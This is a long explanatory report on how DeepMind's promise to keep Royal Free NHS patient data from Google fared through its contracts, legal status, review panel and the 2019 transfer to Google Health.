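# Data-sharing promises by AI companies and whether they survive corporate change: DeepMind's pledge to keep patient data from Google

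## DeepMind, the Royal Free hospital and the Streams app

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company founded in London in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 and kept it as a separate legal entity inside what is now the Alphabet group. In 2015 DeepMind began receiving patient records from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield. The records were for Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when a patient showed signs of kidney injury. They included names and addresses, and nobody had asked the patients for consent. From 2016 DeepMind publicly promised never to link this data to Google accounts, products or services. In 2018 it announced that Streams and its team would move to Google, and in 2019 the trust signed new contracts with Google.

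Companies often make promises about data, and then their managers leave or the companies reorganise, merge, are sold or go bankrupt. "Corporate change" here means any such event that alters who controls a company or its data. The Royal Free case is useful for studying what happens to such promises because it is well documented. DeepMind published its contracts with light redactions, a regulator investigated, and a patient's lawsuit later produced witness evidence from inside the project.

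### What Streams did

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), nine outsiders DeepMind appointed to scrutinise its health work, put its incidence at 13–18% of hospital admissions. According to Royal Free London, AKI causes an estimated 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The early stages have no symptoms, so the main warning is a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and someone has to spot that rise in the lab results.

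Before Streams, hospital staff had to collect information by hand from several systems to spot acute kidney injury. Streams ran each new creatinine result through a decision tree that compared it with the patient's earlier readings. NHS England had issued this "national algorithm" to all hospitals in June 2014. If the change was large enough, the app sent an alert to a dedicated iPhone that only certain clinicians could use, and they could open the patient's test results and history on the same phone. By the companies' count, the app produced about 52,000 alerts.

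Streams did not use AI, and critics reasonably found it odd that an AI company had built it. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who broke the story, complained that neither side had properly explained the choice. Their 2017 paper, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, gives the fullest early account of the deal. Part of the explanation is that AI was supposed to come later. In October 2015 the companies asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a project that would use machine learning to predict AKI, and the committee approved it on 10 November. The companies have since told the High Court that they never pursued that project and used Royal Free data only for Streams. The patients' side could not contradict this, though its barrister noted how little the companies had disclosed about when and why they dropped the wider plan. After the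 regulator's ruling in July 2017, DeepMind was still describing Streams as ready for "AI-powered clinical alerts" in future.

### What the records contained

Creatinine results alone would have been enough to trigger an alert, but the record viewer needed the rest of the data. *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), the High Court judgment on the patient's claim, gives the best description of the data. The hospital's systems generated an electronic message whenever a patient was admitted, moved between wards or discharged, and whenever a blood test or X-ray was ordered or a result came back. A message could include the patient's name, date of birth, address, contact details, sex and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. A separate file held coded past diagnoses and procedures. As Powles and Hodson point out, it covered broken bones as well as the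 diabetes and kidney transplants that might matter to a kidney doctor. The lab data also included results from blood samples sent in by GPs, so some people in the dataset may never have visited a Royal Free hospital. The hospital later added lists of dialysis patients to stop the app raising false alarms about them.

The data sharing is usually said to have covered 1.6 million patients. That figure appears in the regulator's correspondence with the hospital, and Google and DeepMind have not disputed it, although both sides in court agreed that nobody can yet calculate the exact total. Powles and Hodson wrote of "millions" and mentioned that the Royal Free admits about 1.6 million patients in an average year, so the figure seems less certain than its constant repetition suggests.

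The agreement covered five years of past records, but Cían Hughes, a doctor who played a central part in developing Streams, gave evidence that the Royal Free sent at most four years and that much of the older material was unusable. The Royal Free sent one year of lab data and almost nothing else from Chase Farm, its Enfield hospital. DeepMind kept all the data on its own servers, in locked cages that it rented in a UK data centre. Hughes estimated that testers opened the records of only 200–300 patients before the app went live, but the regulator treated all 1.6 million patients' records as part of the test.

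In 2016–17 the Royal Free told DeepMind to delete all data from before about November 2014. A second large deletion, in November 2019, left only data from 1 January 2018 onwards. Google Health had become the hospital's contractor about two months earlier, so it seems to have started with roughly five years of records.

### Timeline

- July 2015: Royal Free clinicians approached DeepMind. An earlier kidney-alert project at University College London had come to an end, and they wanted a replacement.
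- 29 or 30 September 2015: The Royal Free signed an information sharing agreement. The other party was Google UK Limited, not DeepMind. Williams dates it "on or about" the 29th; the National Data Guardian (2017), in a list of the contracts, has the 30th.
- October–November 2015: The data moved. Williams puts both the live feed and the one-off historical transfer in October. Powles and Hodson, relying on the hospital's reply to a freedom of information request, have data flowing from 18 November. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives 18 November as the day DeepMind began processing records for safety tests, which may explain the gap.
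- 28 January 2016: DeepMind and the Royal Free signed a five-year memorandum of understanding about a much wider collaboration. It was not legally binding.
- 24 February 2016: DeepMind publicly launched its health division and Streams, without mentioning how many records it held.
- 29 April 2016: *New Scientist* published Hodson's investigation, which revealed that DeepMind had access to data on 1.6 million patients. This was seven months after the agreement.
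- 10 November 2016: The Royal Free ended its agreement with Google UK and signed two new ones with DeepMind itself, as part of a five-year partnership.
- February 2017: Streams went live at the Royal Free. (The hospital's own account has January.)
- 3 July 2017: The data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in the testing phase.
- November 2018: DeepMind announced the move of Streams to Google. The Royal Free assured Digital Health, in *Royal Free* (2018), that "nothing will change without our consent".
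- September 2019: The Royal Free replaced its DeepMind contracts with contracts with Google Health UK. Around November it stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury.
- July 2021: Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, the second trust to adopt Streams, stopped using it after Google Health said that it planned to retire the app.
- By 31 January 2023: The Royal Free had stopped using Streams altogether.

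When Google announced the shutdown of Streams in 2021, a Google Health representative confirmed that the Royal Free was continuing to use the app "for the near future", as Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. Google may therefore have gone on handling Royal Free records for more than three years after the contracts moved. For nearly all of that time, the hospital was no longer using the app for the kidney alerts that had justified collecting the records.

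### Who answers for patient data

Under UK data protection law, a data controller decides why and how personal data is used and carries the main legal responsibility, including liability for damages. A data processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust states in *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* that it remains the controller, and that Google Health processes the records only so that staff can see them in the app. If that description is right, the move from DeepMind to Google replaced one contractor with another, and the main legal responsibility stayed with the trust.

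It is disputed whether DeepMind was only a data processor in 2015. Its agreement with the Royal Free named the hospital as the controller, but Powles and Hodson argue that a company's legal role depends on what it does, whatever the contract says. They cite an example from the regulator's guidance in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to recover missing cars. The rental firm sets the overall goal, but the tracking company uses its own secret know-how to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it, so it is more than a processor. They argue that DeepMind had similar freedom in structuring and formatting the hospital's data, and so was arguably a joint controller. The review panel's lawyer, Peter Wainman of the firm Mills & Reeve, had access to the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. The regulator pursued the Royal Free as controller,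 which settled the question in practice but did not satisfy the critics.

The other central concept is direct care, which means activity to prevent, investigate or treat illness in an identified patient. Doctors in England owe patients a duty of confidence, a rule that judges developed over time, and it normally stops them passing on what a patient has told them. Direct care is the everyday exception. When a surgeon hands a patient's notes to the nurse on the recovery ward, for example, the law treats the patient as having agreed, which is called implied consent. To use identifiable records for other purposes, such as research or planning, the hospital needs explicit consent or a special approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006.

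The Royal Free and DeepMind argued that Streams was direct care for every patient in the dataset, since any of them might develop AKI one day. By the hospital's own figures, only about one in six in-patients develops it. Powles and Hodson answered that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of everyone in the NHS, and the argument has no obvious limit. The direct care argument is much stronger for patients whose blood tests were going through the alert system. The regulator later rejected it for the testing phase.

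That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforced data protection law until a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September 2026. The change replaced a single commissioner with a board and left the regulator's powers unchanged, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator still called itself the ICO in November 2026, when it wrote to more than 200 health service leaders about staff prying into records (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026).

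The National Data Guardian advises on the use of health and care information. The government created the post in 2014, after care.data, a failed scheme to gather GP records centrally, and gave it to Dame Fiona Caldicott. A letter of August 2018, in which the ICO (2018) asked Caldicott for her view on whether the Royal Free had respected the duty of confidence, shows how the two offices divided their work. The Guardian's influence still comes from advice. In October 2026 the office wrote to a minister about public trust in a new NHS data platform (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026).

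### Four kinds of commitment

A public statement is the weakest commitment a company or hospital can make about data. When Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust adopted Streams, its statement *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care* said that "the data can never be combined with any Google services or accounts". That sounds absolute, but people generally cannot sue over a broken press release unless some other law applies, such as a consumer protection rule against misleading people, so most of the enforcement comes from journalists and embarrassed partners.

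A contract term has more force than a public pledge because the other party can go to court over it, or end the contract if its terms allow. Here the other party was the Royal Free. Patients did not sign the contracts, and in English law an outsider can normally enforce a contract only if it was written to give them that right. The parties can also agree to change the terms, and the Royal Free replaced its contracts twice in three years.

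An undertaking is a formal commitment to a regulator, usually in place of a penalty or an order. The Royal Free gave one to the ICO in 2017, and Google had given one over its privacy policy in January 2015. Only the regulator can follow up an undertaking, which "is not a statutory regulatory power" (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). If an organisation breaks one, the ICO has to use its ordinary tools, which in 2017 included audits, prosecutions and fines on controllers of up to £500,000. An undertaking also binds only whoever signs it. In 2017 that was the hospital, so neither DeepMind nor Google had promised the regulator anything about NHS records.

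A statutory duty, such as those in the Data Protection Act, applies whatever anybody has promised, and it binds a new owner as much as the old one. The regulator can enforce it, and individuals can claim compensation in court, though in practice that is difficult. The patient Andrew Prismall dropped a data protection claim against the companies after a Supreme Court ruling in another case, and the courts threw out his second claim, for misuse of private information, as the law firm BCLP reported in *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025). Data protection law requires a lawful basis and a proper purpose but has no rule about Google in particular. A company that met those requirements and had the hospital's instructions could therefore lawfully do something with the records that DeepMind had told the public would never happen.

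## What DeepMind promised in public and what its contracts required

DeepMind worded its promise about Google in several ways and did not define its terms in any of them. The earliest version appeared in the *Guardian* on 24 February 2016, the day DeepMind announced that it was building Streams. DeepMind gave an assurance that the hospital's records "will never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". On 5 July Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its health work, gave the same assurance in a post called *DeepMind Health: our commitment to the NHS*. Powles and Hodson trace the wording to those two places and say DeepMind repeated it regularly. A shorter version on DeepMind's website left out "products" and said patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

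Other statements came through the press, and *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2018), by the health-privacy campaign group medConfidential, collects some of them. One, given to Sky News in 2017 after a letter from the National Data Guardian leaked, described DeepMind as a British company that "operates independently" although Google had acquired it, and added that no patient data had "been shared with other Google products or services". The claim about patient data covers only the past, so later sharing could not break it. The word "other" is also awkward, since it implies that Streams was already a Google product.

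Google made promises too, telling *New Scientist* in 2016 that identifiable data under the Royal Free agreement "can never be used for research". According to Powles and Hodson, Google handled DeepMind's media relations until at least October 2016, so some of the reassurance about how DeepMind would treat the records came from the company that people were worried about.

The public statements used five different verbs: linked, associated, connected, shared and combined. The last came from a statement by Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust. DeepMind's review panel later asked the company to make the wording clearer.

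### Four ways to read the promise

People could reasonably have understood the promise in at least four ways:

- Nobody will join patient records to Google users' accounts, for example by matching a kidney patient to the same person's Gmail address or search history.
- Google will not use the records in its products, whether to target advertising or to improve something it sells, even if it never matches a record to an account.
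- The records will never sit on Google's infrastructure, meaning servers or cloud storage that Google runs.
- No Google company will hold or handle the records at all.

The published wording plainly covers joining records to Google accounts, and "products or services" covers using the records in Google's products almost as clearly. The wording is less clear about storage on Google's infrastructure. Google sells cloud storage as a service, so in ordinary English a hospital record stored there would be "associated with" a Google service. A company lawyer would probably answer that the phrase referred to services people sign in to, such as search and email.

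The idea that no Google company would handle the data has the least support in the wording, because every version mentions Google's accounts, products or services and none mentions Google as an organisation. It has more support in the context, because someone who was uneasy about Google getting NHS records and heard that DeepMind operated independently would naturally have concluded that Google would not get them.

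But a Google company was already involved when DeepMind first made the promise. Google UK Limited had signed the agreement with the hospital in September 2015, with Suleyman signing on its behalf. Google UK also held the contract for the data centre space where the records were stored. The hospital's medical director, Stephen Powis, wrote about this contract to the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, in the Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016), a letter of 1 July that DeepMind helped to prepare. He wrote that DeepMind arranged its own server space, but that the agreement was in Google UK's name "for group contractual reasons". Four days after the letter, Suleyman published his commitment to the NHS.

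So if the promise meant that no Google company would have anything to do with the records, it was untrue from the start. Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt DeepMind's sincerity. More likely, its staff meant something narrower, that DeepMind was separate from Google in the ways that mattered to them, and did not regard a signature or a lease as a link.

If DeepMind made a promise about infrastructure, it kept that promise in 2016. The records were on DeepMind's servers in a third party's building, and according to Cían Hughes's evidence in the patients' lawsuit, DeepMind kept them apart from everything else the two companies processed. Part of the reason may have been practical, since Powis mentioned in the same letter that Google had no fully provisioned data centre in the UK.

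The phrase "patient data" leaves another gap. It clearly covers a record with a name on it, but much less clearly covers the same record with the name removed, or software trained on a million such records. DeepMind's contracts treated identifiable and anonymised data differently, and its public statements about Google did not clarify what the phrase covered.

### The September 2015 agreement

The first contract was the eight-page information sharing agreement. Subir Mondal, the Royal Free's head of information governance, signed for the hospital. Suleyman signed for Google UK, "presumably with authority", as Powles and Hodson put it.

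Clause 5 of the agreement, quoted in the High Court's judgment in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023), sets out the purposes. The parties described a platform called Patient Rescue, which would provide "Analytics as a Service" to NHS hospitals. It would produce safety alerts for acute kidney injury, which became Streams, and real-time analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". Taken at face value, that allowed Google to build tools for any disease, and the agreement did not restrict the use of AI to do it.

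The contract was much broader than DeepMind or the hospital was telling the public. After *New Scientist* published the story, Google said that it would not use the full scope of what it had signed, and that DeepMind was only building a kidney app. The companies maintain that this is what happened. But the contract did not require it, so for the first year the limit to kidney injury was only a promise.

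The agreement did impose some limits. The Royal Free stayed the data controller, and DeepMind had to process the data on the hospital's instructions. Data used for anything other than a patient's direct care had to be pseudonymised, with names and other identifiers replaced by a code. Google UK could anonymise the data for research if the research had formal ethics approval. The project was to end on 29 September 2017, when the patient data would go back to the hospital and DeepMind would destroy whatever remained.

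The agreement had no clause on keeping the records apart from Google's other data. Powles and Hodson call this "the Google question" and treat it as a serious omission, given that Google signed the agreement and makes its money from personal data. A ban on sharing the data with Google would have made no sense, because the contract gave the data to Google and clause 5 described DeepMind as "a group within Google UK Ltd". The parties would have had to name the people or systems inside Google that were allowed to have the data, and they did not.

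Even people with a professional interest in the contract had trouble working out its terms. Caldicott and her advisers met the hospital and DeepMind on 26 May 2016. Afterwards, in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian’s Panel*, Caldicott (2016) wrote that she understood the contract to bar DeepMind from using any of the data for research or other secondary purposes, and she asked the hospital to correct any mistakes in her account. She also asked why the parties had used what appeared, from the copy she had seen in the media, to be a contract between two data controllers.

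In his reply of 1 July, Powis told her that her understanding on research was correct. Strictly, it was not, because clause 5 allowed research on anonymised data. Powis probably meant identifiable data, since elsewhere in the letter he discussed using anonymised or pseudonymised records for research beyond kidney injury. He answered her other question firmly, saying that the arrangement was between a controller and a processor. He added that the hospital and DeepMind had drafted it together and made sure it contained the obligations the law required.

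The parties seem not to have followed their own agreement in at least one respect. Under it, the hospital shared historical records only "to aid service evaluation and audit on the AKI product", but doctors used those records in the app to look at a patient's trends and past illnesses, a different and more useful purpose. Powles and Hodson noticed the mismatch. It probably did patients no harm, but it suggests that nobody was checking practice against the contract very closely.

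### The January 2016 memorandum

The memorandum of understanding that DeepMind and the Royal Free signed on 28 January 2016 was not legally binding, so it did not protect the records or entitle DeepMind to more of them. It is still the best evidence of what the two sides wanted. They looked forward to "a wide-ranging collaborative relationship" covering research and "associated enterprise activities". The Royal Free would be an "Anchor Partner", meaning a key site for developing future projects. The memorandum listed ideas such as predicting which patients would deteriorate, die or be readmitted, managing beds, deploying junior doctors, and reading traces of a baby's heartbeat during labour.

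The hospital openly gave "reputational gain from a strategic alliance" with a very high-profile partner as one of its reasons for working with DeepMind. Powles and Hodson conclude that DeepMind mostly wanted data for machine learning research and a place to test products.

The two sides agreed that every project would need its own agreement, but this was a weak safeguard. The September 2015 agreement already covered tools for a wide range of conditions, arguably including several of the ideas on the list. The public learned of the memorandum only in June 2016, through a freedom of information request.

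### The November 2016 contracts

On 10 November 2016 the Royal Free ended its agreement with Google UK by letter and signed two contracts with DeepMind, a services agreement for the app and an information processing agreement for the data. These were the hospital's first binding contracts with the company that held its records, and they came thirteen months after it signed its agreement with Google UK. The review panel thought the new terms "much improved" and more like an ordinary deal between an NHS hospital and an IT supplier.

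The plainest account of the terms is the Royal Free's *Key Q&A for media*, a briefing of answers the hospital's press team had prepared for journalists. It was marked as confidential, but the National Data Guardian later released it. According to the briefing, DeepMind could process the information only to get it to a nurse or doctor at the right time, and could not "do anything else with it whatsoever". The agreement would last until 2021, and before then DeepMind would return the data to the hospital or destroy it, unless the parties extended the agreement. DeepMind would log every access to patient data, and the hospital could inspect the logs.

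The press briefing was not a contract and was written to reassure, but the law firm Linklaters, which audited the arrangement in 2018, reached the same conclusion on the main point. According to the summary that Royal Free London published, DeepMind "is not permitted to use patient information for any other purpose" than providing Streams. King (2018), writing for DeepMind in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, reported that the auditors recommended one minor amendment to the processing agreement, which would require DeepMind to tell the hospital if it thought the hospital's instructions broke data protection law.

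The new contracts limited what DeepMind could do with the records but did not much reduce the records it received. The press team said the types of data were "broadly the same" as before, with small additions such as dialysis information, and that it expected DeepMind to process around 2 million records. The figure usually given for the first agreement was 1.6 million.

The limit to Streams was also looser than it sounds, because Streams could grow. When Suleyman announced the partnership on 22 November in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* (2016), he planned to extend the app over five years to sepsis and other causes of organ failure, and to add messaging and task management. He also hoped the underlying system would support the first AI tools, from DeepMind or other developers. If a product can become almost anything a hospital finds useful, a contract that restricts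 a company to that product in effect lets the hospital decide how far the restriction goes.

medConfidential raised a version of this problem on the day. DeepMind was building an interface through which other software could request patient records, and the group asked whether it was contractually, legally and operationally independent of the Streams app. Its own answer, in medConfidential's *Deepmind try again* (2016), was that it was clearly none of those things. If that is right, a rule about Streams was also a rule about a much more general piece of infrastructure.

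The purpose limit covers the first two readings of the public promise well. Running Streams requires neither advertising nor matching patients to Google accounts, so DeepMind could do neither under the contracts. The limit does very little to cover the other two readings, because a company can run a kidney app on Google's servers, or employ Google's staff to run it, and still use the data only for that app. Many of the people who were worried cared about who had the records, but the limit only concerns how they are used.

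In English law, a party to a contract cannot transfer its obligations to anyone else, even another company in the same group, without the other side's agreement. This usually happens through novation, in which a new party replaces the old one. In 2018 the hospital told Digital Health that nothing would change without the hospital's consent, which was broadly the protection the general law already gave it. The hospital therefore had a veto over which company handled the records, and in 2019 it agreed to the change.

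The duty to return or destroy the data had a similar weakness, because it gave patients some protection if the relationship ended, but the relationship kept being renewed. Under the 2015 agreement, the duty would have fallen due in September 2017, but the parties replaced that agreement about ten months early and DeepMind kept processing the data under the new one. The second deadline, in 2021, was also superseded when the hospital signed with Google Health in September 2019. The large deletions in 2016–17 and November 2019 happened because the hospital asked for them.

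DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the contracts, which few companies do, but the release was a little untidy. medConfidential, which logged events through the morning of 22 November, had expected the documents at midnight. It found them after DeepMind updated its website at about 9:30, behind a link in the last paragraph. The copy of the 2015 agreement lacked its first schedule until the afternoon. The contracts also contained redactions, which DeepMind described as minimal. The Royal Free, citing commercial interest, also blacked out parts of its summary of the agreements' "material points" before the National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) released it.

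### Whether DeepMind was only a processor

Everything so far assumes that DeepMind was a data processor. Its status mattered for the promise because the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, placed the statutory duties on controllers. As a processor, DeepMind would have been bound mainly by its contract with the hospital. If it was a joint controller, it also owed duties directly under the Act, which the regulator could enforce whatever the hospital wanted.

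Powles and Hodson argued in early 2017 that DeepMind was a joint controller of the data. The 1998 Act required a controller to have a written contract under which the processor "is to act only on instructions from the data controller". They argued that the 2015 agreement failed this test because it gave no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on the hospital's instructions, or that nobody would repurpose the data or link it to other datasets held by Google or DeepMind. They thought the governing document mattered, not what the companies would actually have done with the data, and wrote that "Assurances from the parties are not what matters here".

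They added that the hospital did not seem to know how DeepMind was processing the data, which strengthened their case that DeepMind had too much freedom to be a mere processor.

They also doubted that the 2015 agreement was properly a contract. English law generally enforces a promise only if each side gives something in return, and the agreement didn't say what either side was giving. This seems to me their weakest point, since the hospital supplied data and DeepMind built it an app, and a court would probably have easily found that to be an exchange. In June 2017 DeepMind told Business Insider that it charged the NHS only "modest service fees", so the later deal at least appears to have had a price.

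Their criticism about instructions also looks overstated. According to the High Court's summary, clause 5 provided for DeepMind to process the data on the Royal Free's instructions, and Powis had told Caldicott that the agreement required this. Their point about linking is stronger, since nobody has pointed to a clause in the 2015 agreement that expressly forbade linking.

The review panel commissioned the opposing opinion from Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve and published a summary of it in July 2017. The panel asked him whether DeepMind was a controller or a processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act or committed a breach of confidence, and whether the redactions in the published contracts were appropriate. It told him that the purpose was not to provide DeepMind with a defence. DeepMind offered to answer his questions and supply any further documents he wanted. It also funded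 the opinion, through the £50,000 annual budget that the panel controlled.

Wainman classed DeepMind as a processor and found no evidence that it had violated its agreements with the Royal Free or breached confidence. But he criticised DeepMind for not doing enough to calm fears that it would combine patient data with other data held by Google. The panel said that combining the data would have "breached the contracts between [DeepMind Health] and the Royal Free", and that there was no evidence DeepMind had ever intended to do so.

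That is the strongest support anyone has given for the claim that the promise had legal backing, but it comes in a parenthesis. The panel published the security reviews and clinical assessments as appendices to its report, but not the opinion, so outsiders cannot see which clause Wainman relied on.

Wainman's conclusion is closer to Powles and Hodson's argument than it looks. Powles and Hodson examined only the 2015 agreement and left the November 2016 contracts for later work, whereas Wainman had all of them. Even the 2015 agreement can support both views. It had no express ban on linking, but a processor that has to follow instructions breaches its contract if it links data without being told to. An express ban differs from this general duty when the hospital agrees to linking. Suppose that in 2016 someone had proposed adding data from patients' phones to the hospital's records to predict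 who would deteriorate. This would have fitted the wording "detection, diagnosis and decision support" rather well. If the contract had expressly banned linking, the hospital would have had to amend it, and if the contract was published, the amendment might have attracted attention. Without the ban, an instruction from the hospital could have been enough.

The regulator also treated DeepMind as a processor in 2017, as DeepMind (2017) pointed out. DeepMind's staff had broader objections to Powles and Hodson's article and sent the journal a letter of response, which it received on 28 July 2017, according to an editorial by its editor, Luis Kun. The journal printed the letter with a reply, *Response to DeepMind*, in which Powles and Hodson (2018) insisted that they were "technology optimists" and did not want to keep digital services out of hospitals.

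Because the panel accepted that DeepMind was only a processor, it decided that any legal problems with the data in testing were "matters for the Royal Free" and declined to comment on them further. As a processor, the company that had made the public promise had very few duties of its own under the Act. A processor that starts using records for its own ends does become a controller, because it is then deciding the purpose. If Google had matched the records to its users' accounts for its own benefit, it would have had to justify this under the Act, and it is hard to imagine how. But this rule would not have applied if Google had stored the records, or supplied the staff, on the hospital's instructions.

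### Why only the hospital could enforce the contracts

Under a rule called privity, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If DeepMind had broken its contract by linking a patient's record to a Google account, the patient would have had the most to complain about but almost certainly could not have sued under the contract.

The rule can be harsh. In *Beswick v Beswick*, which the House of Lords decided in 1967, a coal merchant handed his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after the merchant died. The nephew stopped paying. The Lords held that the widow could not sue on the promise in her own name, though it was meant to support her. She won only because she was administering her husband's estate and could sue in his place.

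Parliament softened the rule with the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly gives them the right. They can also enforce a term that "purports to confer a benefit" on them, unless it appears from the contract that the parties did not intend them to be able to. The contract must identify the outsider, but a class or description such as "patients of the Royal Free" would be enough.

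A patient could make a respectable argument under the second heading, because a limit on what a company may do with medical records protects the patient's confidentiality. The argument against is that the hospital needed those terms for itself, because the 1998 Act required them, and that patients benefit only as a side effect. The courts have interpreted this heading narrowly. In *Dolphin Maritime*, a 2009 shipping case, the High Court held that a term does not purport to benefit someone merely because they will be better off if the parties perform it. Commercial lawyers also tend to avoid the question by adding a standard sentence that excludes third-party rights.

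Nobody has tested the point on the Royal Free contracts, since neither of Andrew Prismall's lawsuits was a contract claim. His lawyers used the 2015 agreement, which was supposed to keep the data safe, as evidence against the companies. The first wrong they alleged was that Google and DeepMind had obtained the records with a contractual right to use them for more than direct care.

DeepMind's public promise was probably not a contract in its own right, because the Royal Free's patients did nothing in response to it. The hospital had been sending their records for months before the patients heard of the promise. Courts do occasionally enforce an announcement to the world. In 1893 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had to pay £100 to Louisa Carlill, who had caught influenza after using its product as directed, because it had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone who did. But Carlill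 had bought and used the smoke ball in response to the advertisement.

That leaves the hospital, which could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the misuse, claimed damages, or ended the contract if the breach was serious enough. Damages would have been a weak threat, because a party can generally recover only its own losses, and most of the harm would have fallen on patients. The Royal Free also had reasons to avoid a dispute. It wanted the app and had hoped for prestige from the partnership, and after July 2017 any lawsuit over the records would have drawn attention to a regulator's finding that the hospital itself had broken the law. These reasons might well have made it slow to object to a doubtful breach, though they don't mean it would have ignored a blatant one.

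The hospital could also agree to change the terms. Where outsiders have rights under the 1999 Act, the parties normally cannot cancel or rewrite the term without their consent once they have accepted or relied on it. Patients without such rights had no say when the Royal Free and DeepMind rewrote the terms in November 2016, or when the hospital replaced them with Google's in September 2019.

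## The review panel and access logs DeepMind set up for itself

Patients could not enforce DeepMind's contracts with the Royal Free, and the hospital had reasons to be lenient with its partner. Although the law did not require it, DeepMind also appointed a panel of outsiders to examine its health work and publish their findings, and announced a system of tamper-evident logs that would record every use of patient data.

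### Who sat on the panel and who paid for it

DeepMind announced the Independent Review Panel in February 2016, along with its health division. Accounts differ on whether the panel was a reaction to bad publicity. Research Professional News described it as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, wrote that DeepMind invited the reviewers long before any criticism. The Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists on science stories, said DeepMind approached the members in June 2016, after *New Scientist* had published its investigation. DeepMind may have announced the idea in February and finished setting up the panel that summer.

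Mustafa Suleyman chose all nine members, none of whom had worked with him before. He wrote that DeepMind wanted people who "could be angry and critical". The members included Julian Huppert, a former MP who became the chair; Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*; Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

The panel's members had unusual freedom for a company's advisers. They signed a short pledge but no confidentiality agreement, and they could talk to the press whenever they liked. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. The panel set its own agenda, elected its own chair and hired outside experts without asking DeepMind's permission. Its only duty was to publish an annual report, and Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, wrote that DeepMind had no say in the contents. The members could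 see anything in DeepMind Health except confidential patient data.

The panel's £50,000 budget had to cover a secretariat and outside experts. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. The members worked unpaid as a sign of independence, but some could not spare the time.

In its 2017 report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel considered asking a charitable foundation to pay its members, which would have been more independent, but worried that people would ask why a third party should save DeepMind money. It preferred a fee from DeepMind, provided that members served fixed terms and were appointed more independently. In its reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health agreed to the fee and set it at £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS.

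Appointments to the panel did not become much more independent. Under the terms in the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's 2018 report, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman, who had made the promise about Google, held that post in 2018 and so could reject anyone nominated to check it. The panel agreed to these terms and to DeepMind's request for at least five working days' notice before it published anything outside its annual report.

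The fee was probably too small to influence people with careers like these, and nobody has suggested that Suleyman blocked a candidate. The veto was still a bad design and easy to avoid. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, had praised the panel in July 2017 and suggested open applications for future members. The 2018 terms did not mention open applications. Three new reviewers, including the barrister David Lock, replaced Horton and two others that year.

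The panel also had no power to make DeepMind do anything. It could recommend changes and embarrass the company in public, and it existed only as long as DeepMind Health did.

### The 2017 report

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the regulator ruled against the Royal Free. It addressed the main public worry by writing that, "as far as we can ascertain", DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google.

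The panel worded its finding carefully, and the evidence behind it was fairly thin. The members had talked to DeepMind's staff and read its unredacted contracts, and their lawyer had advised that combining the records with Google's data would have breached those contracts. The panel did not describe any test of whether records were reaching Google. Its finding is good evidence that DeepMind had no such plan and that nobody on the panel came across a transfer, but an inspection of the data flows would have been stronger evidence.

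The security review was more thorough. The panel invited three firms to bid and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the work and visited the data centre. They found 11 vulnerabilities:

| What First Base examined | Low | Medium | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams iPhone app | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Web interface between the app and DeepMind's systems | 8 | 0 | 0 |
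| Server set-up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data centre and software development | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medium-severity problem concerned files on some servers that any user on the network could supposedly alter. DeepMind Health answered that a person would first have to log in to the server, which it said it controlled tightly, but it promised to reduce the number of such files. One minor problem was that the app stayed logged in by keeping an access token on the phone, and a skilled attacker might have extracted a user name from the token.

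The panel published the security reports in full. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would do the same, and it replied that it had no need to because it knew its software was secure. DeepMind's openness compares well with that. But the review was about keeping intruders out, and good security would not stop DeepMind from sharing the records it already held with Google, which was what the promise concerned.

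First Base also examined only systems that DeepMind controlled. The panel likewise limited its legal review to DeepMind. It had not discussed the data transfer with the Royal Free, and it left any legal problems with the testing to the hospital.

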